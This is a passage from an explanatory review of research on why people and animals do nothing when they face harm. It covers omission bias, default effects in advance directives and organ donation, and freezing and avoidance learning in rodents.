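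Letting the timer run out paid off only slightly. Onlookers deducted an average of about 24 cents from people who openly took 90 cents and 16 cents from those who ran out of time, leaving them with about 66 and 69 cents respectively. Participants didn't expect even this advantage. Their guesses of the usual fines averaged 24.4 cents for openly taking 90 cents and 22 cents for running out of time. With those fines, running out of time would have left a person two to three cents worse off. The guesses come from everyone in the experiment, not just those who could take money, but they suggest that people weren't only trying to save on fines. They may also have wanted to avoid being condemned, even if it meant keeping less money.

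Onlookers thought it less wrong to run out of time than to take 90 cents openly, with average ratings of 4.6 and 5.6 out of 7. The victims, whose money was taken, saw almost no difference, with ratings of 4.6 and 4.8.

Baron, whose work on omission bias the researchers were challenging, replied in a blog post, *Is the act-omission distinction strategic?* (2011). He argued that someone who runs out of time may have been distracted, confused or unable to decide, so onlookers have a good reason to be lenient because the harm might not be intentional. In his view, participants were hiding their intentions, and the experiment did not test omissions where the intention is clear. Baron also noted that running out of time was worse for both people than openly taking 90 cents, so the experiment could not measure whether people prefer inaction when the outcomes are equal.

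His first objection is strong, and it suggests that timeouts may also have risen because the threat of a fine gave people more to think about, so some needed more than 15 seconds. His second objection is correct but doesn't undermine the main finding. The worse payoff gave people a reason to avoid the timeout, yet about half of them still timed out when an onlooker could punish them.

Baron doubts that fear of punishment could explain omission bias in general. People show the bias in vaccination questions, where he thinks others would be more likely to punish a failure to vaccinate, and in stories where nobody could detect the harmful intention. And if people do nothing because onlookers are lenient about omissions, that leniency still needs an explanation.

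*Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which bystanders could punish people for acting and for failing to act in the same event. Groups of five played for real money over several rounds. In one version, a player could press a red button, which earned that player 40 units and cost a victim 120. Two others could then press green buttons to restore the victim's money, at a total cost of 40. The harm lasted only if the first player pressed red and neither of the others pressed green. A bystander could propose fines for all three, which the victim could accept or reject.

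In another version, the harm required two people to press red but only one to leave green alone. Punishing that one person would have been more efficient. Players still preferred to punish those who had pressed red, but they often fined the people who had done nothing as well.

This comparison avoids the problem of judging two separate stories. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of inaction, because the person who pressed red created the loss and profited from it, while the person who left green alone only declined to pay for somebody else's mistake. An onlooker could reasonably judge the first person more harshly even if neither choice required pressing a button.

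### Which designs can isolate a preference for inaction

Researchers can isolate a preference for inaction only if participants have no other reason to do nothing. Few experiments with real consequences meet this condition.

| Experiment | How a person did nothing | Harm from acting and from inaction | Other possible reasons for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Let a timer run out | One shock or five | A rule against hurting the single mouse, freezing, disbelief |
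| Meals | Left a switch alone | One lost meal or five | A rule against taking the single child's meal |
| Shocks to people | Left the third person alone | One shock or two | The same kind of rule, fairness, avoiding responsibility |
| Dickinson's ties | Clicked "Do nothing" | Equal | A rule against redirecting harm, the label, the order of the options |
| Taking money | Let a timer run out | Inaction was worse for both people | Slowness, hiding one's intention |

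The mouse experiment and the studies of meals and shocks can show how many people would rather do nothing than sacrifice one victim for several, but not why. In Dickinson's ties, both options did equal harm, but "Do nothing" was a button, so the ties don't show how many more people would have chosen it as a true default. The timer in *The Omission Strategy* provided a true default, and the follow-ups in which people had to select the same result show that the default mattered. But that experiment measured the appeal of taking money without openly choosing to, and most people who do nothing in a life-and-death dilemma have nothing to gain.

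The Ghent researchers could use their apparatus for equal-harm trials by putting one mouse in each cage and tossing a coin to decide which one is in danger. Comparing results from the press-or-wait and two-button formats would separate the effect of the default from an objection to redirecting harm.

Each student should choose only once, because people in the human-shock studies changed their answers to make up for earlier suffering. A practice round with a harmless button would identify students who fail to respond in time. The experimenter would also need to leave the room and keep the answers anonymous. Otherwise, some students might let the timer run out because doing so looks less like a choice to anyone watching.

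## Defaults when the danger is one's own: electric shocks and end-of-life care

A student who refuses to redirect a shock towards somebody else may be obeying a rule against harming people, or may not want the blame for picking a victim. Neither reason applies when the only person in danger is the one with the button, so if people still do nothing, something else is stopping them.

### Waiting for a shock

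Gaurav Suri, a psychologist at Stanford University, wanted to know why so many patients put off things they know would help them, such as seeing a doctor or filling a prescription. In *Patient Inertia and the Status Quo Bias* (2013), he and his colleagues used electric shocks to simulate the problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Patients Do Nothing* describes their three experiments.

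In the first study, participants were going to get a shock whatever they did, but they could shorten the wait. Most people would rather get a shock over with than sit dreading it. Half of the participants had to choose between the long wait and the short one. The other half got the long wait unless they asked for the short one, which they could do at any time, and most of the time they didn't ask.

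The second experiment gave people a much better reason to act. Anyone who did nothing was almost certain to get a shock, and pressing a button made a shock far less likely. Participants who were free to do nothing still failed to press almost half the time. Afterwards, they all told the researchers they would have expected everybody to press, and they couldn't explain why they hadn't.

Suri and his colleagues call their result status quo bias, but it better fits the definition of a default effect, because people who simply liked the present state could have kept it in the forced choice too. Nobody has compared a forced choice with a press-or-wait format for the red and blue buttons.

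Some people mind shocks less than researchers assume. *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reports that 88.6% of participants gave themselves a shock during time set aside for thinking. The figure was lower, at 79.7%, in a second study where people had already felt each kind of shock, so curiosity seems to be part of the reason. But curiosity can't easily explain why Suri's other group pressed less than the forced-choice group, since both were presumably just as curious.

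Postponement is harder to rule out. A person who can press at any time may intend to press but wait too long, and the researchers would then count her among those who accepted the shock. Others may have frozen, as many animals do under threat. For a patient who never books an appointment, postponement is the whole problem. A dilemma with a ten-second limit leaves less time to postpone, so the rate of almost one half may not apply there.

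### The effect of having pressed once

In Suri's third experiment, everyone was free to do nothing. During the practice trials, the researchers told half of the participants to press the protective button once. In the real trials, these participants were much more likely to press it.

Pressing the button took as much effort after practice as before, so effort can't explain the difference. But participants may have taken the instruction to press as advice, concluding that the researchers wanted them to press. Telling people to press an unrelated button during practice would show whether the movement alone is enough to produce the difference.

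The result also makes it harder to use a practice round to identify slow responders, because practice may make everyone else more ready to press. Researchers comparing two formats should therefore give the same practice in both.

Repetition seems to weaken other defaults as well. In *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?*, participants repeatedly chose what percentage of their medical costs to pay themselves. In the second round, a group whose starting policy covered everything chose 32.2% on average, a group that started with shared costs chose 37.8%, and a group without a starting policy chose 35.8%. By the fourth round, the first two groups' averages were nearly the same, at 31.3% and 32.6%. None of the differences after the first round was statistically significant, which could mean that the default effect had faded or that the experiment was too small to detect what remained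 of it.

*On the Effect of Practice on Exploration and Exploitation* mentions a strike on the London Underground that improved commuters' choice of route by forcing them to try others. But unlike Suri's participants, who already knew what the button did, the commuters learned something new.

### Hard judgments

In *Overcoming status quo bias in the human brain* (2010), Stephen Fleming, Charlotte Thomas and Raymond Dolan gave 16 participants a task with no danger, which was to judge whether a tennis ball had landed in or out. On each trial, a computer named one of the two answers as the default. The participants accepted it by continuing to hold down a key, and rejected it by letting go and pressing another.

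Participants favoured the default when the ball was hard to call, but not when it was easy. They also made more mistakes when they accepted the default, so they weren't using it as a reliable hint. Accepting the default meant keeping a finger on a key, so they weren't choosing it to rest their hand.

If difficulty also strengthens the default effect in moral choices, the default should matter most in equal-harm trials. This is a guess, because a ball being hard to see is different from a choice being hard to justify. Default effects also occur in easy decisions, such as the one Suri's participants often failed to make.

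Fleming and his colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. The subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement, was more active when people rejected the default on a difficult trial, but a scan can't show whether that activity caused the rejection. *Subthalamic stimulation causally modulates human voluntary decision-making to stay or go* provides more direct evidence about cause, because the researchers stimulated the structure through electrodes in patients with Parkinson's disease. When free to choose whether to act, the patients tended not to, and stimulation reversed this tendency. But Parkinson's disease makes it hard to start a movement, so the tendency may be a symptom of the disease.

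### Choosing how to be treated near death

An *advance directive* is a document in which people record the treatment they want if they become too ill to decide. Laura Kressel and colleagues found that students and elderly outpatients were more likely to refuse life support on an imaginary directive when refusal was the default. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues later tested the effect of defaults in real directives in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013).

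They recruited 132 outpatients aged 50 or over who had incurable lung cancer or another incurable chest disease. A computer assigned each patient to one of three forms. One was already marked to make relief of pain and suffering the goal and to decline treatments such as a feeding tube. Another was marked to make longer life the goal and to accept the treatments. The third had no marks. Patients could change any marked answer by crossing it out and initialing a different one.

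| Patients who... | Comfort pre-selected | Nothing pre-selected | Life extension pre-selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| chose comfort as their goal | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| declined a feeding tube | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| declined resuscitation | 42% | 32% | 20% |

For intensive care, ventilators and dialysis, the differences ran the same way but were not statistically significant.

These figures cover the 94 patients who completed a usable form. If everyone who didn't return one is counted as not having chosen comfort, the shares choosing comfort fall to 50%, 47% and 31%. Halpern and colleagues regard that assumption as implausible, and they are probably right, since some of those patients must have wanted comfort, but the resulting shares are useful as lower estimates. Most of the remaining difference comes from the life-extension form.

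The unmarked form wasn't perfectly neutral, because it listed comfort first and people tend to pick the first option on a list. Halpern and colleagues point out that this may hide part of the effect of pre-selecting comfort. It may also exaggerate the effect of pre-selecting life extension, because that form listed the options in a different order from the unmarked one. Leaving the unmarked form blank also meant that relatives and doctors would decide, and hospitals usually try to prolong life.

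The researchers conclude that many seriously ill people have no deep-seated preference about their care at the end of life. This conclusion is limited because they turned away 391 people who already had an advance directive, the patients most likely to have settled views.

### Telling patients about the default

After the patients returned their forms, a researcher phoned each of them, explained what a default was and how the three forms differed, read back the patient's answers and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 patients reconsidered. One sent in a new form that changed only the person who would make decisions for him, and the other never returned one. Two months later, patients in all three groups were equally satisfied with their planning, with average scores above 4.5 out of 5.

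Halpern and colleagues take this as a sign that patients were content to be guided. But the phone call also had a default. Patients who said nothing kept the answers already on the form, and changing them meant filling in another form and signing it before two witnesses or a notary. The call shows that few patients were upset enough to do that. The researchers could have tested whether patients agreed with their earlier answers by reading out the options again and requiring a new choice.

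More thought might not have changed many answers, though. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a trial in which researchers urged some seriously ill hospital patients to deliberate and made others answer intuitively. The two groups made similar choices about life support in four imagined states of illness. The trial didn't test defaults, so it doesn't show that a default effect would remain if patients deliberated.

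The default may also have looked like medical advice, because the form came from the patients' own hospital. Before agreeing to take part, patients learned that their form would be chosen at random and that every form offered the same choices. This should have made the marks look less like a recommendation, but it may not have fully removed that impression, since nobody explained the marks in full until the phone call.

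### The larger trial and what happened to the patients

In *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), Halpern and other colleagues repeated the comparison with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics. Among the 264 who returned a valid form, 63.5% chose comfort when it was pre-selected, 49.5% when nothing was, and 37.5% when life extension was. The gap between the two defaults was 26 points, compared with 34 in the smaller trial.

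The researchers followed the patients for about 18 months and mainly measured how many days each patient was alive and out of hospital. The median was 554 days for patients assigned the comfort form, 486 for the unmarked form and 550 for the life-extension form. After statistical adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from 10% fewer such days with the comfort form than with the unmarked form to 23% more. Quality of life, place of death, hospital admissions and costs didn't differ between the groups either.

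The choices may still have mattered. Nearly half of the patients never returned a valid form. Among everyone in the analysis, 33.9% of those assigned the comfort form chose comfort, compared with 22.0% of those assigned the life-extension form. Even if doctors had followed every directive, the default could have changed the treatment of only about 12 patients in 100, and only once those patients could no longer speak for themselves.

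Relatives and patients may also overrule choices that came from a default. In the conference poster *Choices Influenced by Defaults Are More Likely to be Overridden*, Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) paired 1,706 participants as imaginary patients and spouses. The patients filled in a directive with or without comfort care pre-selected, and the spouses saw the completed directive and knew about any default. Both then imagined that the patient would die without treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a granddaughter.

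The default roughly doubled the odds that a patient would select comfort care. It also increased by about 30% the odds that someone would later override the directive. This increase appeared when patients had accepted the default, but there was no sign of it when they had rejected it. Participants were also less confident in choices made on a form with a default. That could be sensible, because some people who leave a preselected option in place have no opinion. However, the story gave everyone a reason to prolong life, so it probably led to more overriding than there would be in a real hospital.

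If a mark on the form can decide the answer for a quarter of patients, a doctor can learn less from the form about what a patient wants than it seems. In *Ethics of default options for advance directives*, Halpern calls for planning that considers patients' goals and values more broadly.

### Which of two defaults moved people

Organ donation is the most famous example of a default effect. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein described it in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). Nearly everyone counts as having agreed in countries where people are donors unless they object, but far fewer do where people have to sign up. Countries differ in many other ways, so Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people.

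One group imagined moving to a state where they would not be donors unless they signed up, and 42% agreed to donate. A second group would be donors unless they declined, and 82% stayed donors. These two results alone can't show whether the second default raised the rate or the first lowered it, but a third group had to choose without a default, and 79% agreed. The default of not donating therefore appears to account for nearly all of the difference between the first two groups, by holding back people who would have donated if they had had to choose.

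That reading may be too strong. When 79% of people already agree, a default in favour of donation has only the other 21% left to win over. A simple model allows for this. Suppose that a proportion k of people go along with any default, and that the rest choose as they would without one. If n is the share who agree when there is no default, then

share agreeing when agreement is the default = k + (1 − k)n

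share agreeing when refusal is the default = (1 − k)n

The difference between the two is k, whatever n is. In the donation experiment, k is 82% − 42%, or 40%. If both defaults are equally strong, the share who agree without a default should be 42% divided by the remaining 60%, or 70%. The actual share was 79%. With just over 50 people in each group, a nine-point gap could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that one default was stronger than the other.

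The same calculation works for the advance directives. It also works for *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer that used two unmarked forms, one listing comfort first and the other life extension.

| Choice | When it was the default | When the opposite was the default | k | No default, predicted | No default, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
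| Organ donation | 82% | 42% | 40% | 70% | 79% |
| Comfort, 2013 trial | 77% | 43% | 34% | 65% | 61% |
| Comfort, 2020 trial | 63.5% | 37.5% | 26% | 51% | 49.5% |
| Life extension, Chinese patients | 66% | 33% | 33% | 49% | 58% or 37% |

In Halpern's two trials, the predictions are close to what patients chose on the unmarked form, so the two defaults seem to have been about equally strong. The results from the Chinese patients show how unreliable a neutral condition can be. On the unmarked forms, 58% chose life extension when comfort came first and 37% when life extension came first. Pre-selecting life extension added 8 points compared with the first figure and 29 compared with the second. Part of that gap may be chance, but researchers who want a neutral comparison should still vary the order of the options, in button experiments as well as on forms.

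### The average effect and doubts about it

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 participants. Every study compared a default in favour of an option with a default against it. The average difference was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 sets of results where the outcome was a choice between two options, the average difference was about 27 percentage points.

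Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons between a default and a forced choice, so the 27-point figure is the difference between two opposite defaults. Changing from a two-button format to a press-or-wait format accounts for only part of that difference. In the simple model, k would be 27%. If 60% of people would choose an option freely, making the alternative the default would lower that share to about 44%, a drop of 16 points.

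An ordinary default effect is about the right size to decide the vote between the red and blue buttons. In YouGov's poll, 64% chose blue. If waiting counted as red and 27% of those people waited, blue would get about 47% of the vote and lose. The equations that Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted to their questionnaires imply a k of only 17%, which would leave blue with 53% and save everyone. Neither the 27% nor the 17% comes from a vote in which each person must guess what others will do, and the default might change those guesses too.

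Results varied widely around the average. In 46 of the 58 sets of results, the default had a clear effect in the expected direction. In ten it had no significant effect, and in two it had a clear effect in the opposite direction. Only about 2% of the variation appeared to be due to chance. Defaults had stronger effects on consumer choices and seemed to have weaker effects on environmental ones. A researcher planning a new experiment can expect some default effect, but not necessarily one of 27 points.

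Publication bias could also have inflated the average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for it with a method that looks for gaps in the spread of results and fills them with hypothetical studies. It added eight studies and raised the average to 0.80, whereas one would expect the average to fall if failed studies had gone unpublished. They suspect that researchers are less inclined to report another success when the effect is already widely accepted. A second test found no significant asymmetry in the results, but they warn that it is unreliable when results vary this much.

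Later work has made the reassurance look weaker. Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a larger collection of studies on *nudges*, changes in the way a choice is presented that leave every option open. After they corrected for publication bias, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. The collection mixed defaults with very different methods, such as reminders and labels, so an average near zero doesn't mean that defaults have no effect. But the drop does show how much the estimated effect can depend on the method of correction.

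The 2020 trial of advance directives is less vulnerable to selective reporting than most of this literature, because its researchers registered it in advance and would have had clinical results to report whatever the patients chose. The default effect was smaller than in the first trial but still substantial.

### Effort, implied advice and reference points

Researchers usually give three explanations for default effects. Keeping the default may take less effort. People may read it as advice from whoever designed the choice. They may also treat it as a *reference point*, something they already have, so that choosing anything else feels like giving it up.

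Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the three by having two trained raters judge how much each study's default relied on each one. Defaults that looked more like advice had larger effects, as did those that looked more like the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference. The raters agreed only moderately about advice and ease, and the result for the status quo became borderline under a stricter analysis.

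The finding on ease is the least informative, because few of the studies made the default much harder to leave. Governments sometimes do, as in Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later needed a notarised statement. If the default effect grew after such a change, much of it could be due to the effort of opting out.

Physical effort is a poor explanation of Suri's results, because pressing one button takes almost none. It doesn't explain the tennis results well either, since letting go of a key was no harder when the ball was difficult to call. The mental effort of deciding is a more plausible explanation there, because close calls take more of it. In Suri's second experiment, though, even deciding seems to have taken little effort, because the better option was so obvious.

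*Partitioning default effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) gives more direct evidence for reference points, from three experiments on what people think about while they choose. People seem to think first about what is good about the default, and by the time they consider the alternative, fewer of its advantages come to mind. When the researchers changed the order of these thoughts, the default effect became weaker. If effort or advice were the whole explanation, changing the order should have made little difference.

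Implied advice could still matter in a life-and-death experiment. Researchers could test for it by letting participants see a coin toss set the default. If the default effect then disappeared, implied advice would be the likely cause. If people still waited as often, the cause would more likely be effort, a reference point or a simple failure to respond.

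## Animals in danger: freezing, fleeing and pressing a lever

Freezing could explain why some of the people in Suri's experiments waited for a shock they could have prevented. Researchers can study freezing more directly in animals, which aren't trying to please an experimenter or avoid blame. But a rat has to learn the rules from experience, by finding out what happens when it moves and when it stays still. If it does nothing, it may not have learned the rules, or it may be too frightened to follow them.

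### Moving to safety and staying still

In an *active avoidance* task, an animal has to act to prevent harm. A rat is in a box with two chambers, and a light or tone warns it that a shock is coming through the floor. The rat avoids the shock only if it crosses to the other chamber in time.

In a *passive avoidance* task, the animal has to refrain from acting. Rats prefer dark places, so a researcher can put a rat in a lit chamber and shock it when it enters the dark one next door. On later trials, the rat can avoid the shock by staying in the light.

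In both tasks the rat can press or wait, but waiting brings the shock in active avoidance and prevents it in passive avoidance. A rat that never moved would fail every active trial and pass every passive one without having learned anything. The review *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* reports that rats of the WKY strain, which typically cope with danger by keeping still, learn passive avoidance faster than the more common Sprague-Dawley rats. It is hard to tell whether WKY rats are better learners or just freeze more.

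*A forebrain hub for cautious actions via the midbrain* tested the same mice on both kinds of task. In 12 mice, researchers destroyed neurons in the subthalamic nucleus. This is the structure that was more active when people rejected a default on a difficult tennis call. The mice became much worse at moving to avoid a shock but could still avoid punishment by staying put. Moving and holding back seem to depend partly on different circuits, although any injury that makes an animal move less would also make holding back easier.

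### Why a lever is harder than a doorway

The psychologist Robert Bolles thought that many avoidance experiments revealed more about instinct than about learning. His paper *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970) is named after the innate defences of each species, such as fleeing and freezing. According to *Safety out of control*, a review of research on dopamine and defence, Bolles argued that an animal masters an avoidance task quickly only when the task requires something it would do in danger anyway. The less the response resembles an innate defence, the harder the task is to learn. An animal's choice of defence also depends on its surroundings, including whether it can see a way out.

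Rats should therefore be quick to learn to run or freeze, and slow to learn to press a lever. Later experiments broadly fit this prediction. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, rats learned in two days of training to step onto a platform when a tone warned of a shock. In *Characterization of Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Dynamics during Positive and Negative Operant Reinforcement*, rats trained with a lever for much longer, with 14 sessions in which a press stopped a shock and then ten in which an earlier press could prevent it.

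By the end, the lever group failed to press on only about one trial in 12. They avoided shocks about as often as they escaped them, which suggests that on many trials they still pressed only after the shock had begun. They also had an advantage, because they were already pressing levers for food and for contact with other rats. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much harder a lever is, but they show that a rat can learn to use one in self-defence. Lever pressing is therefore best seen as difficult for a frightened rat rather than impossible.

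Fear can even suppress a response that a rat already knows. In *Phasic dopamine release in the rat nucleus accumbens predicts approach and avoidance*, rats could press a lever to get a reward after one cue and to prevent a shock after another. A third, neutral cue signaled neither reward nor shock. In nine sessions from five rats, the rats pressed less after the shock cue than after the neutral one, although pressing was useful only after the shock cue. The researchers had selected these sessions because the rats avoided shocks poorly, and rats did better in other sessions.

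Innate defences can also make an animal act when keeping still would be better. *Safety out of control* describes squirrel monkeys that reacted to shocks by pulling at a restraint and seemed unable to stop, even though pulling brought more shocks. A general preference for doing nothing would have spared them a lot of pain.

According to *Avoidance*, a journal editorial, Bolles concluded that arbitrary responses, which animals learn slowly, give clearer evidence of avoidance learning than responses that resemble instincts. By that standard, a rat gives better evidence that it is responding to the consequences of its behaviour if it gradually learns to press a lever than if it freezes from the first trial.

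### Rats that have learned to escape but freeze

Some rats fail even to cross to another chamber to avoid a shock. *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats* (Laughlin, Moloney and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 25% of rats freeze a lot and avoid poorly with standard methods. The share varies with strain. In *A Window on the Study of Aversive Instrumental Learning*, 66% of Sprague-Dawley rats performed well but only 35% of Wistar rats did, and the poor performers tended to keep freezing through eight training sessions.

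Suppose that 25 out of 100 rats freeze on every trial. If freezing leads to a shock, a researcher who treats behaviour as a choice will conclude that a quarter of the rats accept the shock. The same 25 rats will seem to avoid the shock perfectly if freezing prevents it, even though their wishes are the same and only the outcome of doing nothing has changed.

Many of the frozen rats seem to know how to avoid the shock. Researchers destroyed the central amygdala, which helps to produce freezing, in rats that had spent much of their time frozen in a version of the two-chamber task without a warning signal. The rats then ran between the chambers and avoided shocks. *The amygdala*, a review, suggests that they had already learned what to do but that freezing had got in the way. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* reports that the same damage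 makes no difference to rats that already avoid well.

If the damage had instead made the shock matter less to the rats, they would have had less reason to run. The central amygdala also does more than produce freezing. Kim, Farb and colleagues (2022), in *General and Specific Aversive Modulation of Active Avoidance Require Central Amygdala*, found that rats need it for a tone they associate with shock to increase their avoidance. The operation might therefore make rats perform worse in a task where fear helps.

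Without surgery, Laughlin and colleagues got rats to stop freezing by making the warning before the shock last longer. Every rat then learned to avoid the shock perfectly. So whether a rat does nothing depends partly on how close the danger is. A short countdown might also make some people freeze, although a threat to a stranger in a story is probably much less frightening than a shock to oneself.

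### Helplessness

In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier reported that they could make dogs passive by giving them shocks the dogs couldn't stop. When the dogs later got shocks in a different place, where they could have escaped, many didn't try. According to the review *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, animals that can control the first shocks don't become passive. The review also lists reports of the effect in mice, rats, fish and people.

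*Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes one human version in which one group could stop an unpleasant noise by pressing a button, while another group's button did nothing. In a later test, the people whose button had been useless made no attempt to end the noise, but the others did. The noise alone can't explain why only one group gave up, because the groups also differed in whether pressing the button had worked.

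Seligman and Maier called this effect *learned helplessness* because they thought the animals had learned that their behaviour made no difference. On this explanation, a passive dog is acting on a belief that used to be true. They reversed the explanation in 2016, and *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the newer view. Prolonged shocks alone cause passivity, because they strongly activate brainstem neurons that release the chemical serotonin. Animals instead learn that they have control. If one of an animal's responses stops the shocks, circuits at the front of its brain detect this and dampen the brainstem's reaction.

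The passivity follows prolonged shocks, and *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, notes that animals without that experience don't show it. The reversal therefore doesn't support the idea that doing nothing is the natural response to danger. Even animals that end up passive usually resist at first. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes a vigorous response that gives way to immobility when escape is impossible. Researchers can produce this change in fish larvae less than three weeks old.

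Many animals never become passive. *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* cites a mouse study in which only 22% of the animals became helpless. If all organisms preferred to be passive, more of the mice should have become helpless, particularly after treatment designed to bring out that preference.

Both explanations imply that an animal is more likely to act when it faces a new danger if its actions worked in an earlier one. Similarly, Suri found that people pressed the protective button more often after pressing it once in practice. The resemblance may be superficial, because his participants had not been through a long series of shocks they couldn't stop.

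### When it pays to stay put

An animal that ran from every possible predator would have little time to eat. In 1986, Ydenberg and Dill challenged the common assumption that animals flee as soon as they detect a threat. Their model, which Evans, Stempel and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, describe in a review, weighs the cost of staying against the cost of leaving. In a simple form, an animal should flee when

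chance of capture × cost of capture > cost of leaving

Suppose a bird would lose 100 units if a cat caught it and 2 if it left its food. The chance of capture is 1% when the cat is 30 metres away, 3% at 20 metres and 8% at 10 metres. The bird should stay when the cat is 30 metres away, because the expected loss from staying is 1, and flee at 20 metres, where it is 3. If the bird is so hungry that it would lose 5 by leaving, it should stay at 20 metres and flee at 10. Someone watching the hungry bird stay at 20 metres might mistake its reluctance to leave food for a reluctance to act. Real animals seem to make similar trade-offs. For example, crayfish that haven't eaten are less likely to flick their tails and escape from a threat.

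Shelter matters as well as distance. When an animal knows that a refuge is missing, blocked or too far away, it usually freezes instead of fleeing. Most animals also freeze briefly when they first detect a threat, which gives them time to assess it. An animal facing an ambush predator may already be committed to escaping but wait to move until the predator can no longer change course. If an experiment's time limit expired during that wait, the animal would appear to have decided to do nothing.

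Freezing isn't a form of status quo bias either. An animal that was walking or eating has to stop in order to freeze, so it changes its behaviour as much as one that runs.

In *A synaptic threshold mechanism for computing escape decisions* (2018), Evans, Stempel and colleagues traced how a mouse's brain decides when to flee. They let mice explore an arena with a shelter and showed them a dark spot expanding overhead, as if something were approaching. When the spot was fainter, the mice fled less often and more slowly. One group of cells in the midbrain responded according to the strength of the threat, and a second group became active when the mouse escaped. The connection between them is weak and unreliable, so only strong activity in the first group can set off the second. This connection works as a threshold, and a mouse does not flee until the threat is strong enough to cross it.

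Staying put can also require active restraint in the brain. In *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, mice fled from a faint spot about 37% of the time. When the researchers suppressed a group of inhibitory neurons (cells that reduce the activity of other cells), mice fled from the same faint spot about 82% of the time. In *Tonically active GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape*, Stempel, Evans and colleagues (2024) studied another set of inhibitory neurons, right beside the cells that start an escape.

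Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, found that separate pathways in the mouse midbrain lead to freezing and fleeing, so freezing is more than a failure to flee. A mouse that stays still may be frozen, or it may see too little danger to react. A researcher who records only whether the mouse moved can't distinguish the two cases.

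### Pressing and waiting in people

People, too, may hold back when threatened, but most learning experiments can't show it. They reward people for pressing a button and punish them for pressing at the wrong time, so a preference for pressing looks the same as an attraction to rewards. *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment* (Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues, 2012) separated the two with a *go/no-go task*, in which the right response is sometimes to press and sometimes to wait. The 47 participants saw four abstract pictures, 60 times each, and had to learn by trial and error whether to press or wait for each one.

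| Condition | Correct response | Result of a correct response, 80% of the time | Result of a wrong response, 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to win | Press | Win £1 | Nothing |
| No-go to win | Wait | Win £1 | Nothing |
| Go to avoid losing | Press | Nothing | Lose £1 |
| No-go to avoid losing | Wait | Nothing | Lose £1 |

People did better when they had to press than when they had to wait. Pressing was easier to learn for a win than to avoid a loss, and the opposite was true of waiting. Only 26 of the 47 people met the researchers' standard for all four pictures, which was at least 60% correct overall and at least 80% in the second half.

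Other experiments with the same design compared accuracy for pressing and waiting. In *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning during Pain Avoidance* (Le, Oba and colleagues, 2024), 82 adults were correct 81.1% of the time when they had to press to win and 65.1% when they had to wait to win. In *Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases*, accuracy was 82% for all the pictures that required a press and 69% for those that required waiting. In *Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (Adams, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2020), a group of 75 people was also more accurate when they had to press.

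Guitart-Masip and colleagues explained their results with a model in which three things influence the choice:

pull towards pressing = learned advantage of pressing + b + πV

Here, b is a constant bias towards pressing, V is the value a person has come to expect from the picture, and π is how strongly that expectation affects the urge to press. V is positive for pictures that can bring a win and negative for those that can bring a loss. Apart from a small allowance for random errors, the chance of pressing is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−pull), which is 50% when the pull is zero.

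Someone who has not yet learned which response is correct might have a bias towards pressing, b, of 0.5. If a winning picture adds 0.5, the pull is 1 and she presses 73% of the time. If a losing picture subtracts 0.5, the pull is zero and she presses half the time. The prospect of a loss has cancelled her bias towards pressing, but it hasn't made her prefer waiting.

The experiment itself may have caused part of the bias towards pressing. Participants began with 20 practice trials of pressing a button as fast as they could, and in Suri's experiment practice made people more ready to press. The bias therefore doesn't show that people favour action in daily life.

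Le and colleagues replaced the monetary losses with painful electric shocks. They found no significant difference between how easily people avoided a shock by waiting and by pressing, although waiting should have been easier if danger made people favour inaction. The shocks were tolerable, though, and the researchers left out half of them to stop people moving in the brain scanner, so a stronger threat might have had more effect. Stress may also matter, since *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* found that stressed people had particular trouble learning when to press.

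People may even come to like cues for pressing a button. In *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, participants looked at pairs of pictures after the task and picked the one in each pair they thought more likely to bring a reward. They favoured pictures that had required a press more than their actual winnings could explain.

These findings make it hard to claim that organisms in general favour doing nothing. Rats freeze when a shock is close, mice run when a shelter is near, monkeys pull at a restraint to their own disadvantage, and people in a laboratory are a little too ready to press. Omission bias could still be real, because it concerns blame and harm to others, and no one in these tasks could hurt anybody else. But we would have to explain it separately from freezing in rats, perhaps by the beliefs about causing harm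 that people described in the tennis story.

### Choosing between two levers

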